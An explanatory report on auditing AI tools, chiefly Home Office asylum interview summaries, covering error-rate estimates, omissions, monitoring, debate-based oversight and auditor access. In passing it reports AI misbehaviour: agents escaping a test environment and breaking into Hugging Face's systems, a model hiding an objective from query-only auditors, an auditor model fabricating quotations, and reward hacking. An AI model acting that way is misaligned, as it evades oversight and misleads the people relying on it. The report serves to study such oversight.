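The second check produced a lower estimate of the failure rate. As Illingworth points out, more than half of the 56 summaries failed it, but this is to be expected because someone had already rejected most of them. More surprisingly, at most 30 of the 45 original failures can have been confirmed, so second reviewers had overturned, or not yet reached, at least 15. Counting only the 30 gives a failure rate of 15%, with an interval from about 10% to 20%. This is probably too low. Nobody appears to have rechecked the 139 passes, so the procedure can correct a wrong failure but not a wrong pass.

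### Did the summaries get worse?

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's view that 22% and 15% are both "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. The article also notes that the procedure for failing a summary is unclear.

The pilot and live figures can't be safely compared because the two reviews appear to have used different criteria. In the pilot, specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or had missing information. In live use, according to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, reviewers fail a summary if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency with the interview. An accurate but rambling summary could therefore pass the pilot's test and fail the live one, and the reverse could happen to a clear summary that leaves out a key fact. The real change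 since the pilot may be larger or smaller than the difference between the figures, or there may have been no change.

The live figures are worrying even without the comparison. By the Home Office's own rule, roughly 150 to 220 of every 1,000 summaries are unfit for use. The pilot's specialists stopped bad summaries before they reached a caseworker, but the live checks cover only a sample. Unless there is a filter the Home Office hasn't mentioned, nearly all the bad summaries now reach the caseworkers who decide claims.

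### How were the 203 chosen?

Open Rights Group says that the Home Office checked just 0.3% of the summaries. Illingworth estimates the total at about 70,000 by multiplying the 17,515 cases that the Home Office handles in an average month by four, and acknowledges that the Home Office could replace this estimate with a real figure. The estimate is probably too high, because the summaries were available for only about three of those four months and Tuckett reports that the queue of undecided cases had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025.

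Because the sample is a small fraction of the total, the size of the total hardly affects the interval. How specialists chose the 203 matters much more, and the disclosed figures don't show this. Suppose half of all interviews are long and 35% of their summaries fail, while only 10% fail for short interviews. The true failure rate is 22.5%. If specialists were short of time and picked 80% short interviews, they would expect a rate of 15%. If they picked the same share of long ones because those seemed riskier, they would expect 30%. The margin of error would not reflect either bias, and checking ten times as many summaries chosen the same way would narrow the margin without correcting the bias.

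There can be too few checks to show whether errors affect some groups of applicants more than others. The pilot's evaluators found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but they had too few cases to test the others properly and said this would need continued monitoring. If 20 of the 203 summaries concerned applicants from one country and four of those 20 failed, the true failure rate for that country could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

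### A missing fact does not fail a summary

One of the five criteria on the reviewers' form is relevance, which covers whether the summary includes the most important facts from the interview. A low relevance score does not by itself make a summary fail.

Suppose an applicant describes two arrests and a beating in custody, and the summary describes the first arrest accurately but omits the second arrest and the beating. Everything in the summary matches the transcript, so it does well on consistency. It also reminds the caseworker who the applicant is and what the claim is about, so a reviewer could reasonably call it useful for orientation. It would then pass, even though it omits what may be the strongest evidence of persecution. A stricter reviewer might fail it as useless, but then the result depends on the reviewer rather than the rule. This could be one reason the first and second checks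 disagreed so often.

The rule makes sense if the summary is only a reminder for someone about to read the full transcript, since a reminder can be incomplete. But if some caseworkers rely on the summary instead, the rule lets through the errors they are least likely to notice.

In a better test, the reviewer would read the transcript first, list the facts that could affect the decision, and then check how many of them appear in the summary. The rule could then be to fail any summary that omits a fact that could change the decision. This would take longer than the present form. In the meantime, the Home Office could publish how many of the 139 passes scored badly for relevance, since it already has those scores.

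### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

The government's defence of the tool depends on caseworkers reading all the evidence. Norris told Parliament that they must do so before deciding a claim and cannot use the tool to make the decision. In its regular quality checks, the department assesses whether they considered every document submitted in support of a claim.

The lawyers who wrote the opinion for Open Rights Group find it hard to see how the summaries would save time if caseworkers must read the whole transcript carefully to check them. Illingworth makes the same point about the 23 minutes, which were spent reviewing transcripts.

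This argument is good but not conclusive. People read a long document faster when they already know roughly what is in it, and a caseworker coming back to an interview after several weeks may only need reminding. Caseworkers in the pilot still spent an average of about 49 minutes on each transcript, so most of them can't have ignored the transcripts. But the average would be the same if half of them read for the full 72 minutes and the other half skimmed for 26.

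The casework software could show whether caseworkers read the transcript by recording how long each of them had it open and how much of it they viewed. The lawyers recommend such an audit trail, along with technical measures that make caseworkers open the source. Without an audit trail, quality checkers have to infer from the finished decision whether someone read the evidence. They also check few cases. Tuckett reports that the department had cut its target for routine checks from 3.5% of decisions to 2%. According to Illingworth, the checks do not cover the summaries themselves.

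Tuckett's inspectors collected their evidence in the second half of 2025, before the summaries went live, so they couldn't judge the tool in use, but they did describe the caseworkers who were about to receive it. Of 252 caseworkers who answered a survey question about what senior managers prioritised, 84% said the quantity of their work and 2% said its quality. Fewer than 5% thought their targets were at the right level. Caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months, and no core unit was meeting the target of 75% satisfactory decisions. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the attrition and quality figures don't depend on it. New caseworkers with demanding targets have a strong reason to rely on the summary and skim the transcript.

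The inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the department did not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. The cases show that caseworkers under pressure may not follow rules about AI, including the instruction to read everything.

Applicants could provide a separate check, because they know what they said and would notice if the summary left out the beating. They can already correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, and in August 2026 the new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that they "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. The legal opinion concludes that keeping applicants uninformed is likely to be unlawful, and warns of a significant risk that caseworkers who rely on the summaries will overlook relevant evidence.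 A campaigning organisation commissioned the opinion before the launch, and no court has tested it. Showing applicants the summary with the transcript would be sensible whatever the law requires, and would add little to the existing correction process.

Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. It found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. These figures don't show a benefit from the tools, but they are also weak evidence against them, because the Home Office had already cleared much of its queue and a saving of 23 minutes would be too small to notice in a wait of several months.

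### The policy-search tool

The search tool had even less testing for accuracy. Its pilot ran from October to December 2024, with 50 caseworkers using it and 30 working without it. It saved an average of 37 minutes a case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Users said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. Of those who answered the survey, 79% were confident it represented the country notes accurately, but only 54% wanted to keep using it.

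All of these are opinions, and the published evaluation doesn't report how many answers were wrong. Caseworkers are in a poor position to judge, because they ask the tool about things they don't know. The design helps a little, since the answers come with references and users are supposed to open the full country note. Of the 138 caseworkers who gave an opinion in Tuckett's survey, about half agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. The inspectors described the search tool's effectiveness and reliability as "varied".

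In April 2026, Norris said that experts were still testing the search tool. By August, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, Turley had confirmed that the testing had stopped. It is strange to stop testing a tool whose source material keeps changing. If a government falls or a ceasefire collapses, officials have to rewrite the country notes, and an answer that was right in June may be wrong in July. For example, the tool might draw on a passage about the old government that nobody removed. Earlier tests could not have caught this error because the facts were different then.

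### How an audit goes stale

An audit covers a particular model, prompt and mix of cases. If any of these changes, the old error rate may no longer be accurate.

New models are usually better on average, but they can get things wrong that the old model got right. Suppose an organisation reruns an audit of 400 outputs after an upgrade. The old model made 40 errors and the new one makes 24, so accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. The new model has fixed 30 of the old errors and made 14 new ones. If most of the 14 involve the same type of claim, the upgrade has made the system worse for people making that type of claim, and the improved average does not show this. The organisation can check for this by keeping a fixed set of test cases and running both models on it before switching.

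Repeating an audit on a new version of the tool is easy with labels, because the auditor can reuse the reference answers. With summaries, a new model writes new text, so someone has to read it again. The list of important facts suggested above would reduce this work, because a specialist can write it once for each transcript and then check every later version of the tool against it.

Changes to the prompt can do as much damage, and they are often meant as improvements. Most pilot users who answered the survey did not think the summaries contained the right amount of information. If the developers then asked the model for shorter summaries, it would probably omit more. If they added references to the transcript, which users also wanted, the model could cite the wrong page. The Home Office's evaluators recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full launch. If the developers did so,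 the 9% that Norris quoted in April 2026 applied to an older version of the tool. Outsiders can't check whether the prompts have changed because the Home Office has not published them.

The error rate can also rise when the system stays exactly the same. Suppose summaries fail for 10% of short interviews and 30% of long ones. If a fifth of interviews are long, the overall rate is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

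If half of them are long, it is 20%. Something like this may have happened to the asylum summaries. The pilot ended in October 2024. The Home Office told inspectors that in November it began allowing at least two and a half hours for interviews, and up to three where necessary. Longer interviews mean longer transcripts, and the lawyers cite research in which language models handled information in the middle of a long text worse than information at either end. Interviews still averaged about two hours in the six months to November 2025, so the effect may have been small. Comparing failure rates for long and short transcripts would show whether it was small.

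Illingworth reports that the Home Office has ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Frequent changes are a good reason to do smaller audits more often rather than rely on a single large one, since each change could introduce errors that nobody has looked for.

### Monitoring a live system

The simplest form of monitoring is to check a small random sample every month, scored by the same rule each time. Suppose an organisation accepts a failure rate of 10% and checks 50 outputs a month. It expects about five failures and decides in advance to investigate if there are ten or more. If the true rate stays at 10%, this threshold will cause a false alarm about one month in 40. If the rate doubles to 20%, the organisation has a 56% chance of noticing in the first month and a 91% chance of noticing within three.

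Caseworkers took 72 minutes to review a transcript without help, so 50 checks a month would take about 60 hours. The Home Office already exceeds this rate, having done 203 checks in roughly three months. It could therefore run a proper monitoring scheme with the staff time it already uses, if software picked the summaries at random and the department set the pass rule and the alarm level beforehand. If the true failure rate were 22%, the alarm would go off in most months.

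Incident reports can reveal problems that a small sample misses, such as a rare but serious fabrication, but they are useless for estimating an error rate. Caseworkers could report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if they had used only 1,000 summaries, a failure rate of 15% would mean 150 bad ones, so they would have reported fewer than one in 20. Omissions in particular rarely lead to reports. A one-click question on a random selection of cases, asking whether the summary left out anything important from the transcript, would at least collect answers from people who had no problem to report.

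The Home Office has also struggled to learn from appeals. In 2024, a review unit withdrew some refusals before they reached a tribunal, 74% of them because the decision was incorrect or partly flawed. After the department changed its casework software, it could not send appeal outcomes back to the units that had made the decisions, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. If it has, someone could check whether the summary in each overturned case left out the fact that decided the appeal. That check would miss people who were wrongly refused but never appealed, and people who were wrongly granted protection.

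British public bodies could also pool reports about the same capability from several tools, as in the hospital example from Kellogg and colleagues. According to Illingworth, the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered tools that summarise documents. If three such tools each failed on four of 20 long documents, the interval for each tool's failure rate would be about 6% to 44%. Pooling the results would give 12 failures in 60 and narrow the interval to 11% to 32%. Pooling is only reasonable if the tools use similar models and their reviewers define failure the same way, so the organisations would have to agree on a marking guide first.

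Monitoring achieves little unless someone has decided what will happen when it finds a problem. For an asylum tool, the triggers might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Rerun the fixed test cases before release |
| Ten or more failures in a month's 50 checks | Specialists check every summary before use until they find the cause |
| Longer interviews, or many applicants from a new country | Draw a separate random sample of those cases |
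| A serious error affects a decision | Search earlier cases for the same error |
| A year without a full audit | Carry out a new one |

The numbers are only examples, and a department with more staff could set tighter ones. The second response would bring back the filter from the pilot. That would take considerable staff time, which gives managers a reason to fix the tool quickly.

The Home Office can search earlier cases only if the software has stored each summary with the model version and prompt that produced it. Suppose a monthly sample shows that an update in May made the tool drop the middle of long interviews. The Home Office could use those records to find every long interview the tool summarised after the update, and reopen the refusals in which the missing pages might have mattered. Without them, it would have to recheck every refusal since the launch or leave the mistakes in place.

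## What can an audit show when there is no agreed right answer?

An audit usually compares a model's output with an answer accepted as right. Sometimes experts disagree about that answer, as when two doctors can't agree whether a summary left out anything important. Sometimes the answer exists but would take weeks to establish, like a count that depends on records in five systems. And sometimes no one available understands the work well enough to check it. These problems need different remedies. For example, asking more people helps measure a disagreement but does little good if none of them understands the work.

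### When experts disagree

*OmitEHR* (2026) tested software that looks for missing facts in AI-written hospital summaries. Two doctors judged 250 possible omissions the software found. Both doctors called 71 of them (28%) clinically meaningful, and at least one doctor did so for 141 (56%). The software's precision is therefore 28% if both doctors must consider an omission meaningful, or 56% if one is enough.

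Disagreement also limits the score that any model can reach. Suppose everyone agrees on 60 of 100 labels. On each of the other 40, 70% of qualified people would choose one label and 30% the other. The best a model can do is choose the more common label every time. If one person supplies the reference labels, the model's expected score is:

60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88

When there is no agreed right answer, a model that matches the labeller's answers 88% of the time may have made no real mistakes. A score of 95% would be suspicious, and might mean the labeller had seen the model's answers.

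If three people vote on each label, the more common reading wins 78% of the contested votes, and the ceiling rises to about 91%. With a very large panel, the ceiling would reach almost 100%, but only because the final labels would leave out the minority's reading. If the same people are in the minority each time, say nurses on a panel of mostly doctors, the audit counts their reading as an error on all 40 contested cases. An auditor who keeps the individual votes can report how well the model matches each group.

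Real scores fall in the same way when people disagree. In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. Between five and eight people had already labelled each sentence. Claude matched the human label on 92% of the sentences where everyone had agreed, and on 65% of those where only 50–66% of people had. In every mismatch, the human label was "neutral". For example, Claude labelled a sentence describing machinery for a new plywood mill as positive, though an investor could defend either label.

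Another problem is that people who set the standard after seeing the model's output may be influenced by it. This may have happened in the *EduPanel* experiment with teaching videos, where one researcher settled the correct scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary. As a check, Dong and colleagues also compared the AI with an average of the experts' blind ratings.

Some disagreement disappears once auditors define their terms. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models grade the importance of medical facts. Without a marking guide, the models agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). With a written guide, kappa was 0.66, but that comparison used a different pair of models and different facts, so the guide may not explain all of the increase.

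However, a model may not apply the definition it is given. "You are awful at this" could count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five collections of online text, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial mistakes. The models were also about as confident when given the wrong definition for the task as when given the right one. Casanova and colleagues suggest first having the model explain the term in its own words, then comparing its explanation with the official definition.

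An audit's error rate can depend heavily on how strict its standard is. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI products had written from medical consultations. Claude Opus 5 proposed possible errors, then it and a second model tried to refute each one. In a sample of 1,295 possible errors, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained at least one confirmed error.

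A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors confirmed under the strict standard, but also judged that nine out of nine important-looking candidates rejected under it were genuine errors, so the strict standard was not simply the correct one. Readers can learn little from an error rate unless the auditor publishes the marking guide with it.

### Correcting a total with unreliable human labels

Design-based supervised learning treats the human labels in its random sample as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to human labels that contain errors. The model labels every document, two people label a random sample, and an expert decides the final label for a random subset of that sample.

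Suppose two people label 1,000 randomly chosen complaints as being about staff conduct or not, and an expert rechecks 170 of them:

| The two labellers | Complaints | Expert checks | Expert says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 300 | 60 | 48 |
| Both say no | 600 | 60 | 3 |
| Disagree | 100 | 50 | 25 |

The expert agreed with 80% of the joint "yes" labels, said yes to 5% of the joint "no" labels, and said yes to half of the disputed complaints. The corrected total is:

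0.8 × 300 + 0.05 × 600 + 0.5 × 100 = 320, or 32%

Organisations often send the expert only the disputed cases. Doing so here would have given 300 + 50 = 350, or 35%, because nobody would have found the roughly 90 complaints that both labellers got wrong. Chew and Williams therefore require that every type of case, including those where the labellers agree, have some chance of reaching the expert.

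For each complaint in the sample, the formula is:

corrected human label = *m* + (*V*/ρ)(*A* − *m*)

Here *A* is the expert's ruling, and *m* is a prediction of it from the two human labels, the model's label and other information. *V* is 1 if the expert checked the complaint and 0 if not, and ρ is the chance that the expert would check it. The corrected label then replaces the ordinary human label in the usual correction, which extends the result to complaints that nobody read.

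Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated sets of 50,000 documents, where the true effect of one factor on the label was 1. Methods that treated labels from the model or the two labellers as correct underestimated the effect by 0.41 to 0.85. Their 95% intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 runs of each of three scenarios. Taking a majority vote didn't help, because the labellers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult documents. The new method's intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

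Using only the expert's rulings and ignoring the other human labels also gave valid intervals. The new method reduced the typical error compared with this simpler approach by 17% when the labellers were good, by 10% in a more realistic scenario and by about 1% when the labellers and the model were both poor. On real Wikipedia comments, which crowd-workers had labelled for personal attacks, the reduction was about 15%.

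The method corrects mistakes but can't settle a real disagreement between experts, because it defines the right answer as the expert's ruling. Two experts who rule differently will produce different corrected totals. An organisation in that position could run the correction once with each expert and publish both totals.

### When the answer costs too much to establish

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a harmful wrong answer. A manager asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The model writes a sensible query that counts the rows with that state in the location column. The query returns 2, but the true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and now record the state in the first characters of the site code. Someone who knows the database could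 find the mistake, but probably can't check every query.

Several tests that take less work can reveal errors in such cases. One is to trace each claim to its source. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court papers in debt cases where the defendant had not responded. With software that cited the relevant passages, their accuracy rose by 6% and the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than 25%. Tracing can show that a source supports a claim, but it can't show that the source is right or that the model interpreted it correctly. For example, the answer of 2 sites traces to two real rows, so tracing alone would not reveal an error in it.

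Tracing also can't find omissions, which take longer to detect than false statements. If a summary makes 20 claims and gives a page reference for each, checking them might take 20 minutes. Finding what it omits means reading the whole source, which took Home Office caseworkers about 72 minutes for an asylum transcript.

Model judges can read faster, but they are bad at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues had model judges score correct medical notes and copies that contained one error. A judge that gave random scores would rate the flawed copy lower half the time. The eight judge designs did so 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was a missing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap when models reviewed answer keys. The models caught 71–86% of wrong additions but only 10–15% of omissions.

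Doctors may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may mainly need extra reading time.

The models did somewhat better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but both versions of this method still missed most omissions. One flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct notes, and the other flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

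Fox and colleagues couldn't save time by using existing notes as the answer key. They used models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts, and every note had at least one significant discrepancy. Notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

### Changing a detail and planting errors

Auditors can also change a detail that should make no difference and see whether the answer changes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave manuscripts author affiliations at either prestigious institutions or invented minor ones. If a model's scores differ with affiliation by more than they vary between repeated runs, its reviews depend on something irrelevant. Auditors can detect this without knowing what score each paper deserves. Passing the test proves much less, because a model that gave every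 paper 6 out of 10 would also pass.

Planting errors gives the auditor some known answers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems or settings review them. Each caught between 30 and 71 of the errors. All 11 together caught 93, and the seven they missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and none of the reviews mentioned that some might be unreported.

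These figures depend heavily on which errors the auditor plants. Models caught almost all of the errors in Litvak's first version, so Litvak made them subtler. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5, the best system, made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments about problems other than the planted errors were justified.

Planted errors can be much easier to find than real ones. Venkat and Anjali tested software that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, and the software withheld 70–100% of the answers with each kind. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself, and it also withheld 35.7% of the correct ones. An organisation that reported only the results for planted errors would greatly overstate how well the software protects it from wrong answers.

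Planting can also expose an unreliable auditor. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model had to find odd phrases that researchers had hidden in documents. When it received large batches, it returned neat tables of findings, with page numbers and quotations, but the quoted phrases were not in the documents. Someone who didn't know the hidden phrases would have had no reason to doubt the tables.

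### Repeating the question and waiting for outcomes

If a model gives different answers to the same question, at least one of them must be wrong, but identical answers may all be wrong too, for example if the model misreads a location column the same way on each run. Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 answer 1,534 database questions five times each, and left out 19 that were too unclear or ambiguous to mark. When at least three of the other four runs matched the first answer, that answer was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% overall. Agreement was therefore some evidence that an answer was right, but nearly a fifth of the consistent answers were wrong.

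Even those percentages depend on how the answers are graded. The benchmark's own rule, which requires output identical to its answer key, marked about 54% as correct. A model that graded more flexibly marked 72.9% as correct, and marked about a tenth of the answer key as wrong. After Venkat and Anjali rebuilt the grader, it marked 82.6% of largely the same answers as correct. Two people checked the rebuilt grader on ten answers from another benchmark and agreed with it on all ten. That is encouraging, but ten answers are far too few to show which percentage is most accurate.

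Some answers become known if the organisation waits. A forecast of next month's defaults can be compared with the defaults that happen. But outcomes are often available for only some cases. If a tax office investigates only the returns that a model flagged, it won't find the errors that the model missed. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a hospital treats a flagged patient early and the patient recovers, a correct warning may look like a false alarm.

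### Can a model rebuild the text from its label?

Hansen proposes a way to test labels without human answers. If "negative" is the right label for a passage, a model asked to write negative passages on the same subject should produce something similar to the original. The test has four steps:

1. The model labels the original passage.
2. The model writes, say, 100 new passages with that label and roughly the same subject, length and style.
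3. Software converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar the new passages are to the original on average.
4. The software repeats the calculation many times with one of the model's own passages in place of the original. The label fails if the original's score falls among the lowest 5% of these results.

The score in the third step is:

τ = (1/*N*) × Σ cos(original, new passage *i*)

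The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and is lower for passages with less similar meanings.

The model must also give at least 90% of its own new passages the same label it was asked to write them for, and passages written for different labels must differ from each other.

One test passage was a warning from JPMorgan Chase's annual report about falling oil prices and property values. Claude labelled it negative and gave the same label to all 100 negative passages it wrote. The original passage scored 0.623, just above the threshold of 0.620, so the label passed.

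The test was more revealing when Hansen used a five-point scale. Claude called a news item about Bitcoin "mostly negative", but gave that label to only 7% of the "mostly negative" passages it had written itself, which is a good reason not to use the category. The test rejected Claude's mistaken claim that the JPMorgan passage discussed investments, but it also rejected the correct claim that part of a Bank of America earnings call discussed technology.

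Using a model to validate itself is circular, and Hansen identifies one error that the test would miss. If a model swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes them, the mistakes cancel out. Hansen considers this highly unlikely, which seems right for a complete reversal.

A shared misunderstanding is more plausible. Suppose an organisation defines "toxic" as a personal attack, but the model applies the word to swearing. The model will label friendly swearing as toxic, write friendly swearing when asked for toxic comments, and pass every stage. Casanova and colleagues found that models do apply their own definitions in such tasks. Hansen's test can show that a model uses a label consistently, but not that it uses the organisation's definition.

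The check that different labels produce different passages also has a serious weakness. Hansen calculates the average similarity between negative and positive passages, then sets the threshold by repeating the same calculation with new positive passages. The original result will rarely exceed 95% of these repeats, so a model that ignored the labels would pass about 95% of the time. A better threshold would come from the similarity between passages with the same label.

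This weakness matters for Hansen's larger test on the financial news sentences. The prompt included the original sentence and asked for others similar in style and topic, so the new sentences could resemble the original whatever the label. Among the sentences on which the human labellers had disagreed, the test accepted 15 of the 26 "positive" labels that matched the human label and 13 of the 26 that didn't, so it barely distinguished between the two groups.

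Hansen suggests that in some of these cases Claude noticed things that people missed. For example, it labelled a sentence about €30 million of restructuring costs as negative, although every person had called it neutral. Claude may well be right, but the test can't show whether it is. A failed test is a useful warning that a label or prompt is unclear, but a pass is weak evidence that the label is right.

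### Judging work beyond the reviewer's expertise

Researchers can't score people's judgements unless someone knows the right answers, so experiments on this problem give non-experts questions that better-informed people have already answered. These experiments show how people cope with work beyond their own expertise, but not how they would cope if nobody had the expertise to check it.

Online workers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker that could search the web. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the workers and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to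 89.3%.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the workers also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. When they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence as well, they relied on it too much. As the workers improved with practice, even the search results and quotations alone stopped helping, and some of the help that steered them more towards an answer made them less accurate.

Another approach is to have a model criticise the work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the models sometimes invented problems. Reading the same critique may also make reviewers judge work more alike. In a very small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave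 it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Similar scores could be mistaken for agreement between experts when they mostly reflect the critique.

### Debates between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each model is meant to expose the other's false claims, including ones the person would have missed. Researchers often compare debate with a single adviser that argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong.

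Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims before and after three rounds with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debates, but changed from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. When an adviser argued against the right answer, only 49.3% of the people who had started with that answer kept it. After debates, people were better at judging how likely they were to be right, but still overconfident.

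*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who saw a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser.

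The improvement was statistically significant, but 57.6% is still poor when guessing would give 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the margin of error at about 10 points. Some of the gain could come from people becoming unsure, because switching answers at random would move a score of 41% towards 50%.

Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to more confident people's votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other participants brought no further improvement. Judgements made with a self-rated confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only about a quarter of the total.

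Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debates to train models, reports that a deliberately weakened judge benefited more from extra rounds. But a critic could easily sway that judge by making up quotations. Automatically comparing every quotation with the source would catch the made-up ones.

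Research cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that every oversight method tested became less successful as the model under review grew stronger. A good result with today's model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result with its successor.

Even the answer keys in these experiments may contain mistakes. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements without having specialists verify them. Their questions also had exactly two possible answers, whereas a model's analysis of a company's accounts might contain 80 linked claims and leave out an important debt. Two debaters could argue about every claim without mentioning that debt. An organisation with nobody qualified to judge the analysis could pay outside specialists to check a random sample of the claims and look for omissions in one part of the accounts. It should mark the rest as unverified instead of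 giving the whole analysis an accuracy score.

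## How much access does an auditor need, and can behaviour under test be trusted?

The teams that built CAT and Consult ran the main audits of those tools themselves. Internal auditors know the software, can look at whatever they want and can fix a fault the same day. They also choose the test, the pass mark and what to publish, and they or their colleagues usually want the tool to succeed.

In a commissioned audit, the owner chooses and pays an outside firm and decides what it can see. Outsiders are less attached to the tool, but they may want to be hired again. An audit is fully independent only if someone else chooses the auditor and the owner can't block the findings. An inspectorate or a court could arrange such an audit, though the Home Office has ruled this out for its asylum tools for now.

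### What an auditor can see

An auditor with "black-box" access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. "White-box" access also includes the internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while turning an input into an output.

| What the auditor sees | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Outputs and the source documents | Wrong labels, fabrications and omissions |
| Word probabilities | How close the model came to a different answer |
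| Internal activations | Information the model processed but left out of its answer |
| Training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Prompts, logs and staff | Which version produced an output, what reviewers changed and what managers knew |

Most audits of language-model analytics depend on the first and last rows of the table. Someone checking asylum summaries for missing facts needs the interview transcripts and a record of which version produced each summary. The Home Office could supply both, but probably not GPT-4o's activations, because OpenAI runs the model.

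Owners have real reasons to limit access. Source documents may contain medical records or accounts of torture, and model developers also worry about trade secrets and security. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that even people who can only query a model have extracted its training data, copied its abilities into another model and got around its safeguards. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Some information is both a trade secret and evidence about a model's risks.

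Auditors want more access because some faults don't show in the outputs. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's training data and weights (the numbers adjusted during training) found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

They also describe how little access investigators got after a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to stick to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

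### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps an auditor, and whether other resources can make up for a lack of it. Their "auditor" was a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it received, and the probe's size, which they used as a proxy for computing power.

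The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for one group and for another. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3.

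This makes sense, because the gap is a fact about outputs. Suppose an auditor has 50 yes/no answers for each group and about half are "yes". The margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.20, or 20 points

With 5,000 answers for each group, it is 2 points. An auditor who can run a tool on thousands of documents therefore has little need to see its internals to answer this question.

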